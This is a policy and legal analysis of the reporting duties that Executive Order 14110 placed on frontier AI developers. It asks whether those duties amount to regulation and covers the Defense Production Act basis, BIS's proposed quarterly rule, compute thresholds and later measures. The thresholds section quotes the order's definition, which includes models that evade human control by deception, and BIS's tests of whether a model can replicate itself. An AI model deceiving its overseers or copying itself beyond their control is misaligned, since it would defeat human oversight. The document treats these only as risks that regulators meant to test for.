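# Executive-order reporting requirements for AI developers, and whether they amount to regulation

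## What the 2023 order asked for, and what counts as regulation

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. It required companies training the largest AI models to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. It also gave federal agencies a much longer list of studies, guidelines and proposed rules to write. The order set no safety standard for models and gave no official the power to stop one. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

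People disagreed from the first week about whether the reporting requirements were regulation. The disagreement has continued after the order ended because later measures by the federal government, some US states and the European Union also depend on developers giving information to governments.

### Executive orders and federal rules

An executive order is a president's written instruction, usually to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a primer for Congress, explains that the Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them. Lawyers nevertheless accept the power as part of the office. George Washington used one of the earliest executive orders to request a report, asking his department heads for a clear account of their affairs.

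An executive order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. A president can therefore direct agencies fairly freely, but needs a statute to place a duty on a private company. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial readiness for defense. According to the Congressional Research Service, a valid order has the force of law until a court, Congress or a president voids or revokes it. A new president can revoke it on the first day in office.

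Agencies usually make binding federal rules by a slower route. Congress first passes a statute that allows or requires an agency to make rules. The agency may then publish an advance notice, which FSU Law describes as a preliminary announcement that the agency is considering action and wants information. Next, the agency publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and must cite its legal authority. The public can then comment in writing. *REG MAP 2020* (2020), the government's chart of the process, gives a recommended comment period of at least 60 days, and the agency must consider every relevant point. Finally, the agency issues the rule with its response to the comments. The Office of the Federal Register says a rule generally cannot take effect until 30 days after publication.

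A pre-regulatory step is anything that comes before a final rule, such as a study, consultation, guideline or proposed rule. It may lead to a binding rule but is not binding itself, so a company that ignores a proposed rule breaks no law. Most of what Biden ordered in 2023 consisted of such steps.

### The reporting duty and the agencies' tasks

The order, published in full in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), did two quite different things.

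Section 4.2 imposed reporting duties on a few companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covers large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Until the Secretary set other criteria, models counted if their training used more than a set amount of computation. The companies had to describe their training activities, how they protected the finished model, and how it performed in red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find dangerous abilities or weaknesses. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

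This is a reporting duty, a legal obligation to give information, with no obligation about how the model must behave. A substantive rule requires or forbids conduct, for example by setting a test that a model must pass. Licensing is stricter still, because the law forbids an activity until an authority permits it. A developer would need the government's consent before training or releasing a model. The 2023 reporting provisions created no such system. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), explicitly rules out reading its section on frontier models (those at or near the highest level of capability) as authority for any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

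One phrase in the 2023 order makes it unclear whether companies had to run tests or only report on them. Companies had to report results from red-team testing "based on guidance developed by NIST", the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Twenty state attorneys general read this as a duty to conduct tests to federal specifications. That reading seems too strong for the period before NIST wrote its guidance, since the order then asked only for the results of tests a company had run. It is more plausible for the period afterwards, because a company can hardly report results on a NIST-style test without running one. Even then, companies would have had to run the test but not reach any particular score.

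Most of the order consists of tasks for agencies. Neil Chilson counted 136 deliverables in testimony to a House subcommittee in March 2024. Chilson is a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) who now works for the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. His testimony, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024), lists 17 reports, 32 new guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations, and describes the other 76 only as "dozens" of projects, processes, plans and events. By his count, about 8 percent of the deliverables were proposals for binding rules.

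One of those proposals, to be made by Commerce, was a regulation that would have required American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with possible uses in cyberattacks. This would have been another reporting duty, but for the seller of computing power instead of the model's developer.

The order more typically required agencies to produce documents. The Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on how financial institutions should manage AI-related security risks. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines on safe development and red-team testing, "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards". The order also required the Department of Energy to build tools for testing whether models could produce outputs that pose nuclear, chemical or biological threats.

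In one provision, though, Biden called for steps to turn voluntary guidance into binding rules. The Department of Homeland Security was to incorporate NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, White House officials were to coordinate steps to make all or suitable parts of them mandatory. This provision is evidence against describing the order as only paperwork. But it was aimed at infrastructure operators and would have affected AI developers only indirectly, through what those operators could buy and use.

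### The dispute of autumn 2023

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, read the whole order and concluded in *On the Executive Order* that it mostly demanded reports, nearly all of them from people inside the government, including follow-ups to earlier reports. A company training a very large model had to disclose that it was doing so and what safety precautions it was taking, but he found no substantive rules on what it could do. He still did not think the order trivial. He expected the reports to point towards later requirements, including safety measures for large models, watermarks on AI output and limits on foreign access to computing power. He also noted the worry that people would mistake the order for real action and so put off taking any.

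In *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) first responded to the White House summary. He welcomed the use of the Defense Production Act to compel information, but thought red-team results were too little. He wanted companies to disclose their training data, energy use, complaint handling and the measurements by which they managed their own systems day to day, with a standards body to oversee the disclosures much as one oversees company accounts. He became far less positive after reading the full text, because the duty applied only to future models trained with far more computing power than existing ones, and so would not cover services such as ChatGPT. He thought the large AI companies had headed off effective regulation for years.

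Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, considered the 2023 order premature regulation. His Hardcore Software essay, *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, compares the order with imaginary limits on the speed of early microprocessors or the size of early databases. He argued that large incumbents would cope easily with dozens of federal offices while new companies would not, and that agencies would use broad words such as "safe" and "responsible" as a starting point for further rules. He also objected to the use of an executive order, because it gives competing interests no formal chance to comment before it takes effect.

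The microprocessor comparison is weak because a legal cap on clock speed forbids faster chips, while the 2023 threshold only determined who had to file a report. Sinofsky's complaint about process is harder to dismiss. He and O'Reilly both thought the big companies had won, Sinofsky because he saw a burden on their rivals and O'Reilly because he saw no burden on the big companies.

Chilson made the most careful case that the order was already regulation. He called the reporting duty a direct regulation of private companies without authority from Congress. He conceded that many of the other tasks were information-gathering within the president's power, but he warned companies not to ignore the resulting guidance, because voluntary guidance can gain legal force through other laws. The FTC can bring a deception case against a company that falsely claims to follow a standard. After a data breach,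 the FTC often compares the company's conduct with established best practice to decide whether it acted unfairly. Courts could likewise adopt NIST's testing standards as the measure of reasonable care in lawsuits over harm.

This argument is stronger than most of what critics wrote that autumn because it does not rely on a slippery slope. It is still limited, because the FTC can act only against a deceptive or unfair practice, and a lawsuit requires an injured party. Neither route would require a developer to hold back a model because of a bad test result.

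Others did make a slippery-slope argument. In a second post, Zvi granted that the reporting duty might grow into something burdensome and unnecessary, but said he did not expect it to. One reader replied, "It's a guarantee," and called this the story of every regulation. Another argued that if duties tend to ratchet upwards, opponents should fight them while they are still mild, and that people who want early action against dangerous AI should recognize this reasoning.

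The prediction was wrong for this federal duty. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that would have collected the reports, proposed a rule requiring regular reporting, but Trump revoked the order before BIS finalized it. This is weak evidence about reporting duties in general, since an election intervened. The June 2026 order, which invites developers to show certain models to the government before release, has revived the same expectation. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a note from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advise clients that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

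### A narrow and a broad definition

Mowshowitz and Chilson agreed on much of what the order said. Much of their disagreement came from the word "regulation", which scholars use in at least two ways.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, defines regulation narrowly in *Regulation's Four Core Components* (The Regulatory Review, 2012). He describes a regulation as a rule, or something like a rule, that has normative force and is backed by consequences. It always has a regulator, a target, a command and a consequence. The consequence can be a fine, the loss of a license or a reward. Coglianese says the command can be to disclose information.

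On this view, the 2023 reporting duty clearly had three of the four components: a regulator (the Commerce Department), a target (the developers) and a command (to report). The fourth, a consequence, is less certain, because Section 4.2 names no penalty for a company that does not report. Any penalty had to come from the Defense Production Act. The guidelines and studies do not meet the definition, because nobody had to follow them.

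Julia Black, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, defines regulation broadly in *Critical Reflections on Regulation* (2002) as a "sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others", guided by a set standard or goal and aimed at some broad result. It may involve setting standards, gathering information and modifying behavior, but it does not require a penalty or a government. Black counts a failed attempt as ineffective regulation. Much of the 2023 order fits this definition. Biden stated that the reports were to help ensure "safe, reliable, and effective AI", and the NIST guidelines were an open attempt to shape how companies build models.

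| Measure | Narrow: a rule with consequences | Broad: a sustained attempt to change conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' duty to report (2023) | Yes, if the government can penalize silence | Yes |
| NIST guidelines on red-team tests | No | Yes |
| Proposed rule on foreign cloud customers | Not until an agency makes it final | Yes |
| An agency's study of AI risks | No | Only as part of a wider effort to change conduct |
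| Voluntary review before release (2026) | No, since a developer may decline | Yes |

Academic usage does not settle whether the central element of the 2023 order, a disclosure requirement, counts as regulation. In *What is regulation?*, Koop and Lodge (2015) examined the twenty most-cited articles on regulation in each of six social-science disciplines. They found broad agreement on a "prototype": a public body deliberately sets binding standards for the economic activity of private actors, monitors them and punishes breaches. Scholars agree much less about indirect methods, among which Koop and Lodge include disclosure requirements.

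Whether the order is called regulation or reporting also matters politically, although neither label specifies what developers had to do. Black observes that people sometimes call a practice "regulation" because they want to hold it to certain values, such as accountability, and she thinks they should argue for those values openly. In 2023, a critic who established that the order was regulation could then ask why Congress had not voted on it, while a supporter could avoid that question by calling the order mere reporting.

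### A practical test

A more useful question is this: after a developer reports a dangerous result, must anyone do anything differently?

Suppose a company covered by the 2023 order had tested a new model and found that it gave real help to people trying to make a biological weapon. The company would have had to report the result to the government, along with any measures it had taken in response. If it had taken none, it could have reported that. Section 4.2 did not require the company to fix the model, delay the release or wait for a reply, and it did not require the Secretary of Commerce to send one. On paper, then, the 2023 order's reporting requirements did not amount to regulation.

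Black describes a view of control, drawn from the study of self-correcting systems, in which a system must set a standard, gather information about departures from it and change behavior when they occur. All three are necessary. The 2023 order provided for gathering information, but it left the standards to voluntary guidelines and had no mechanism for correcting a model that did badly.

In practice a report might still have had an effect. An official who read it might have held some other legal power, and a company that expected to disclose a bad result might have worked harder to avoid one. It might also have tested less. Whether a reporting regime changes anything depends on several parts, and a weakness in one can undo the others:

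- the legal power behind the demand, and whether it would survive a lawsuit or a new president
- the trigger that brings a company or a model under the duty
- the questions the company must answer
- the means of checking, from outside the company, that the answers are true and complete
- the use officials make of the answers, including any duty to act on them
- the penalty for silence or for a false report
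- the effect on what developers actually do, which may be small even where the law is strict

Licensing differs most from reporting in what an official can do about a bad test result. Under licensing, the official can refuse permission, and the developer then has to wait or change the model.

### Timeline

- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with its reporting duty and its tasks for agencies.
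- **11 September 2024:** BIS publishes a proposed rule for regular reports from developers of the largest models.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes the order on his first day back in office.
- **2 August 2025:** The European Union's AI Act starts to apply to providers of general-purpose models.
- **29 September 2025:** California's governor signs SB 53, a state law on safety disclosures and incident reports by frontier developers.
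- **December 2025:** New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, which also covers frontier developers.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary government review of some models before release.
- **December 2026:** Congress has bills on frontier AI before it.

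## The legal power to demand reports

Section 4.2 of the 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) but cited no particular provision. In his March 2024 testimony, Chilson suggested that section 705, on gathering information, was the most likely basis. BIS confirmed this six months later in its proposed rule for regular reports (Federal Register, 2024). Biden had told the Commerce Department to use an old survey power on AI companies rather than claiming a new power over them.

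### How the power reached BIS

Congress gave the power to the President, and it then passed down through the executive branch:

1. Section 705, now 50 U.S.C. 4555, lets the President demand information needed to administer or enforce the DPA.
2. President Barack Obama delegated this power to the Department of Commerce in Executive Order 13603 (2012).
3. The department redelegated it to BIS.
4. BIS uses it under its own rules for industrial surveys, 15 CFR part 702. Its 2024 proposal would have added one section to those rules.

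BIS runs these surveys at the request of the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, NASA and other agencies. Most cover employment, supply chains, finances, production and research, and some include a few industry-specific questions. BIS planned to collect the AI reports under the paperwork clearance it already held for such surveys, and it did not need to finish the new rule before starting. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models.

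The whole chain of delegation therefore predated the 2023 order. Biden added an instruction to use the power on AI developers and to keep using it.

### What section 705 allows and punishes

*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, a section of the U.S. Code, gives the President broad power to obtain information from "any person" by regulation, subpoena or other means. He may require reports and record-keeping, inspect books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. BIS proposed to use only part of this power, asking for quarterly notices and written answers. Under the text, officials could also have inspected a data center or questioned an engineer under oath.

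The power covers only information that is "necessary or appropriate" to administering or enforcing the DPA, although the President has discretion to judge what meets that standard. Before anyone uses the power, a competent authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

In return, companies can ask for confidential treatment, which bars officials from disclosing what they submit unless the President determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. BIS promised to treat everything submitted under its AI rule this way. That made sense for information that competitors and foreign intelligence services would want, but it also meant that customers, investors and outside researchers would not learn of a bad test result, so any pressure on the developer would have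 to come from officials.

Anyone convicted of willfully failing to do what the section requires faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to one year in prison, or both. An official who willfully leaks confidential information faces the same maximum penalties. Congress last raised the maximum fine in 1992, from $1,000. A $10,000 fine would be trivial for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The prison term is probably the more serious threat because it falls on individuals, but a prosecutor would have to prove that they acted willfully.

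The government can also ask a court to compel compliance. If a company defies a subpoena, a judge can order it to produce the documents and treat further refusal as contempt. Under section 706, the President can ask a court to enforce any other duty under the Act. These court orders matter more than the $10,000 fine because they prevent a company from paying the fine and still withholding its test results.

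This means that failing to report had a consequence, a point the order itself left open. The reporting duty therefore met Coglianese's narrow definition of regulation, though it regulated only disclosure.

### Why BIS presented safety as a defense question

Section 705 supports the rest of the DPA, which is about whether American industry can supply what national defense needs. The Act defines national defense broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Even so, a question about whether a chatbot helps people make biological weapons does not obviously belong in an industrial survey, so BIS had to connect the two.

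BIS's first argument concerned supply. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers use AI models to improve accuracy and maneuverability, and makers of satellites and radar use them to separate signals from noise. Other governments are building large models into their defenses, so BIS argued that American defense companies must be able to do the same. The government therefore needed to know how many companies were developing such models, or had the hardware to do so, to decide whether to stimulate more development.

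BIS then extended the argument to safety. Military equipment that relies on an unpredictable model might injure or kill people, so officials needed to know how developers tested their models. Hostile actors might disable or manipulate a model, so officials also needed to know how developers protected it. Foreign adversaries or non-state groups might use the models to build weapons, so BIS wanted the results of tests of whether a model could help develop biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or replicate itself.

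Most of this is ordinary reasoning for a buyer who wants to know whether a component will fail. The last step is a stretch, because a model that helps an amateur make a pathogen is dangerous whether or not any defense contractor uses it, and that danger is unrelated to supply shortages. BIS justified this step by saying that the results would help the government decide whether to invest in the defense industrial base, counter the dangerous abilities, or secure better safeguards against theft and misuse.

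BIS's reasoning does not cover harms to the general public. Biden's order had also raised concerns about fraud, discrimination and job losses, but BIS could not easily present those as defense supply problems and did not try. BIS also did not say what a developer should do after a bad result. It wrote of ensuring "adequate safeguards" but identified no power to make a company adopt them. It mostly described how the government would use the information for its own decisions, such as which models were secure enough for defense work and where to invest.

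### The objections to using the Act

Chilson's main objection was that Congress wrote the DPA to increase production. Officials typically use it to prioritize government contracts, under Title I, or to pay for new capacity, under Title III. Biden instead used it to demand confidential documents from companies that might have no government contract. Chilson accepted that section 705 supports industrial-base assessments, but he pointed out that these usually help officials decide where to use Title III. New duties on large models would, if anything, discourage production. He predicted that this use of the Act would mainly produce "reams of filings" and a precedent for presidents to regulate the economy on their own.

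Past practice supports him. The examples in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) include COVID-19 supplies, baby formula in 2022, natural gas for California and bottled water for Puerto Rico, all attempts to get goods to people who lacked them.

Section 705 is less helpful to his case. It applies to any person, with or without a government contract. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The section does not require a study to lead to spending. The government had the better argument on questions such as who is training large models and with how much computing power. Its argument was weaker on the weapons tests and the open-ended schedule. Requiring a company to file every quarter for years is closer to supervision than to a study, even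 though the section allows the President to require reports and does not limit how often.

Chilson also argued that the DPA is an emergency power and that there was no emergency, since AI had developed over decades and the United States was ahead. This is his weakest legal point. Section 705 applies whenever the Act is in effect and does not mention an emergency. Even Title I does not currently require one. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, a limit that would be unnecessary if the law already contained it.

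His remaining argument was that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress, which was considering 78 AI-related bills at the time, and that a president cannot act ahead of it by making a general reference to the DPA. The simple reply is that Congress had already legislated by passing the DPA in 1950, and that pending bills do not withdraw a power it has granted.

A challenger could also have argued that a 1950 law on industrial readiness did not clearly authorize federal oversight of AI safety, which would have been harder to rebut. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. BIS's best answer would have been that its program was small in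 scale. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced, and it was asking them only for information. That answer would have become less convincing if the thresholds had stayed the same while more companies crossed them.

No court is known to have ruled on these legal questions. BIS never issued a final rule, which would have been the natural target for a lawsuit.

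### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually accept laws that require companies to report plain facts about their business, but they are more suspicious of laws that make a company express an opinion.

Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, show how such a challenge might have gone. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court ruled against a California requirement that online businesses write reports on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. California had pointed out that the reports would stay confidential, but the court thought the First Amendment still applied. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled against a requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

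The location of a computing cluster and a test score are both facts. BIS's final topic was broader, covering "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", and a company might have had to give an opinion to answer it. That question would have been the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. The California laws are only partly comparable, because they made companies pass judgment on lawful speech, while the federal questions were about weapons, hacking and the security of models. The First Amendment therefore looks like a better argument against particular questions than against the reporting duty as a whole.

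### Why the power does not extend to licensing

Even on the broadest reading, section 705 could not have supported a licensing system, because it authorizes only ways of gathering information. A developer that answered every question would have met the section's requirements even if the results it reported were alarming, and a judge could not have used the section to order anything more.

During the Korean War, the Office of Price Stabilization used section 705 to gather information for administering price controls, which the government imposed under another part of the Act. Those controls ended in 1953. Congress has never added rules on AI models to the Act that officials could use section 705 to administer in the same way.

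The Act's other main titles do not provide a power to restrict AI development on safety grounds. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies. Under Title I, the President can make a company accept a government order and fill it first, and can also allocate materials. Allocation is the Act's closest equivalent to a power to restrain private activity, but its conditions concern scarcity. For example, the President may have to find that a material is scarce, essential to national defense and impossible to obtain otherwise without serious disruption to the civilian market. A president might conceivably use allocation to send scarce AI chips to defense work, which could delay a private training run, but that decision would depend on who needed the chips, not on a model's safety results.

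Congress would have to pass a new statute to create a licensing system. The statute would need to forbid training or releasing certain models without permission, name an agency to grant it, and set the standard a model must meet. It would also need deadlines for decisions, a right of appeal, and a penalty large enough to deter a very rich company. Some bills now before Congress would let officials block models.

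### The emergency power behind the cloud rule

The 2023 order also proposed requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained certain large models. This duty had a different legal basis, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Under IEEPA, the President must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The President can then investigate, regulate or prohibit many transactions in which foreigners have an interest, and can require records and reports about those transactions.

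President Obama had declared the relevant emergency in April 2015, over cyberattacks from abroad. In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, Trump used it to order Commerce to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. The rules were meant to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. In 2023, Biden directed Commerce to also propose requiring reports on foreign customers' AI training. Commerce published a proposal covering both duties in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the 2023 order.

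Chilson's complaint that there was no emergency does not apply here, at least formally, because a president had declared one. IEEPA also gives the government much more power than section 705. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, and the government can prohibit transactions as well as require information about them. Trump's 2021 order allowed Commerce to restrict or cut off some foreign customers' accounts.

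Commerce's power under IEEPA is closer to licensing than anything in the DPA, but it depends on a foreign party. Commerce could use it to learn that a foreign company was training a model on rented American machines, but not to regulate an American developer training a model on its own machines for American customers.

### What the revocation ended

Trump withdrew Biden's instructions to Commerce when he revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, so BIS no longer had an order to collect regular reports. Revoking an order does not automatically cancel what agencies have done under it, so three days later Trump told agencies to review those actions and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his own AI policy.

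In strictly legal terms, developers lost few existing duties that day, because the quarterly reports had never become compulsory.

The power under section 705 survived because it came from Congress. Obama's 2012 delegation also remained in effect, and the Congressional Research Service still treated it as current in August 2026. Information that companies had already submitted remained protected as confidential. Under section 706, the end of an order does not prevent a prosecution for an earlier offense, so a company that had willfully refused to answer the 2024 survey could in principle still have faced charges.

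BIS still takes part in industrial surveys. In November 2026, Newsroom America listed a Pentagon announcement that the Pentagon and BIS would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on barriers to additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). As long as the DPA is in force, a future administration could send AI developers another survey without a vote in Congress.

### Whether the Act is still in force

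Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950. It lapsed in October 2025. A law passed that November revived it until 30 January 2026, and the annual defense act then extended it to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The latest extension, a section of a stopgap spending bill printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*.

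The Act was therefore still in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire within days. Representative Joe Courtney expected Congress to extend the stopgap into March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. The DPA would need its own clause in that extension, as it did in September.

It is unclear how a lapse in the Act would affect section 705. The section extends the President's powers under it for two years after the Act stops being in effect, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list it among the provisions exempt from expiry. A company that received a survey during a lapse would have a reasonable argument for refusing to answer.

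The House bill that would restrict Title I would also renew the Act until 30 September 2031. It would raise the maximum fine under section 705 to $100,000 and stop the President from using the section to obtain sensitive personal information. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by August no senator had introduced a matching bill. The Congressional Research Service describes no provision in the House bill that would authorize or forbid surveys on AI safety. The bill would create a subcommittee to study how emerging technologies, possibly including AI, affect national defense.

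### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use the DPA for a different purpose against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and wanted to keep limits that barred the military from using Claude to power autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in such uses and wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose.

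Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to agree. Copp and Duncan report in *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff* that a senior defense official said Hegseth would otherwise invoke the DPA to compel the company to let the Pentagon use its technology.

This was a threat to compel supply, so section 705 was not the relevant power. Specialists doubted that the Act went so far. Joel Dodge of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator told AP that no government had used it to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. Chilson had similarly complained that the 2023 order used a supply law for something new. Hegseth's plan was still closer to the Act's usual purpose than Biden's order was, because Hegseth wanted a product rather than information.

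Hegseth does not appear to have carried out the threat. CBS News' *Hegseth demands full military access to Anthropic's AI model Claude* reports that officials were already considering designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and pushing it out of government work instead, because they were not sure they could trust it. The Pentagon did blacklist the company from military contracts, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

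## Who had to report, and what they were asked

Section 705 lets the government question almost anyone, so Biden's 2023 order used the amount of training computation to identify the few companies whose models mattered. BIS kept that test in the rule it proposed in September 2024.

### The thresholds

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) that performed well at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

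A company cannot know before training whether its model will turn out that way. Biden's order, published in the Federal Register, therefore set numerical conditions to apply until Commerce set its own. A company had to report any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication. For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The owner of a computing cluster had to report it if its machines were in one data center, exchanged data at over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

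BIS kept the 10^26 figure for models and the 10^20 figure for clusters but changed other conditions. Its proposal, also in the Federal Register, left biological models to a separate survey. It raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded clusters with slower connections. It also dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data center. Under the original wording, a company could have avoided reporting a cluster by splitting it between two sites.

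The duty would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organizations, including their foreign branches, and to anyone in the United States. BIS defined "company" to include universities and nonprofits. A foreign developer training a model abroad would have had nothing to report. The rule would therefore have missed a good part of the field. In April 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI models, counted about a quarter of known large models as Chinese.

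### Counting the operations

Developers can estimate training computation in advance with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. BIS specified that a combined multiply-and-add counts as two operations. Otherwise, a company could have halved its total by counting the pair as one.

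Take a model with 400 billion parameters, about the size of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, and train it on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

This is 4 percent below the threshold. Developers then usually train the model further, for example by rewarding good answers. If this adds 10 percent more computation, the total rises to about 1.06 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

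It is unclear whether the company would then have had to notify BIS. The 2023 order counted the computation used to train the model. BIS referred to a "training run" above 10^26, and defined a run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". A lawyer could have argued that the initial and later training were separate processes, each below the threshold. BIS probably did not intend this, since its definition expressly included fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). California's SB 53 avoids the problem by counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original run, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

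The cluster threshold corresponds to about a month of training. Clusters do not reach their theoretical maximum in practice, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40 percent of the maximum, the calculation is:

10^20 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A cluster of this size needs about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing roughly 10^15 operations per second. By September 2026, the largest known AI data center had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. At the same 40 percent utilization, it would perform 10^26 operations in about four days.

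### The quarterly procedure

BIS proposed to start with a short notice from the company and follow up with detailed questions:

1. By 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a company emails BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it plans in the next six months.
2. BIS sends questions, and the company has 30 days to answer them.
3. If the notice or the answers are incomplete, BIS says so and the company has 14 days to resubmit. This repeats until the filing is complete.
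4. If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company has 7 days, though it can ask for more time.
5. Once the company has no more activity above the thresholds, it confirms this every quarter. After seven such confirmations in a row, it can stop.

A company planning to start a large training run in September would have had to tell BIS by 15 April. If BIS had sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would have been due by 31 May, about three months before training began. Officials would have learned who was about to train a very large model and how the company would protect it.

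The schedule was less useful for test results, which exist only once there is a model to test. The deadlines depended on the calendar and on when BIS sent its questions, not on when the company released the model, and BIS set itself no deadline for sending the questions. If a company had finished testing a model in May and released it in June, officials might not have seen the results until after the July notice.

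### What BIS would have asked, and what it left out

BIS's questions had to cover four subjects:

- the company's current and planned work on dual-use foundation models, including its physical and digital security during training
- who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters, which a thief could copy and use), and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and any measures the company had taken to improve safety
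- other information about safety and reliability, or about activities or risks of concern to national security

The four subjects were a minimum. BIS would have sent each company its questions after receiving the company's notice, so people commenting on the proposal could not see them. Companies that had answered the January 2024 survey, however, had some idea what to expect.

For the third subject, the order had tied the red-team results to NIST's guidance, which is why the state attorneys general saw a duty to run tests. BIS dropped the reference to NIST and asked for results from "relevant" red-team testing. Under that wording, a company that had run few tests would have had few results to report. BIS did not prescribe a particular test or set a passing score.

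BIS could have sent a report back for being incomplete, but not for showing bad results. Like the order, the rule would not have made a company wait for officials to respond, so the September run could have started on schedule even if BIS still had questions.

BIS expected the paperwork to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. If 15 companies had to report, the top of its estimate of zero to 15, each would spend about 333 hours, or two months of one person's work. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at around $500 million. Sinofsky had argued that newcomers would struggle under the 2023 order. That seems wrong for the reporting requirement, because a newcomer rich enough to cross the threshold could easily afford to write the report.

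### How many models are over the line

When BIS published its proposal, it believed that all or virtually all models in use were below 10^26. The first model Epoch AI places above that threshold is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. O'Reilly was right that the duty would miss the models people were already using. The duty might still have applied to xAI before the release, since BIS wanted reports on planned training runs and large computing clusters, not just finished models.

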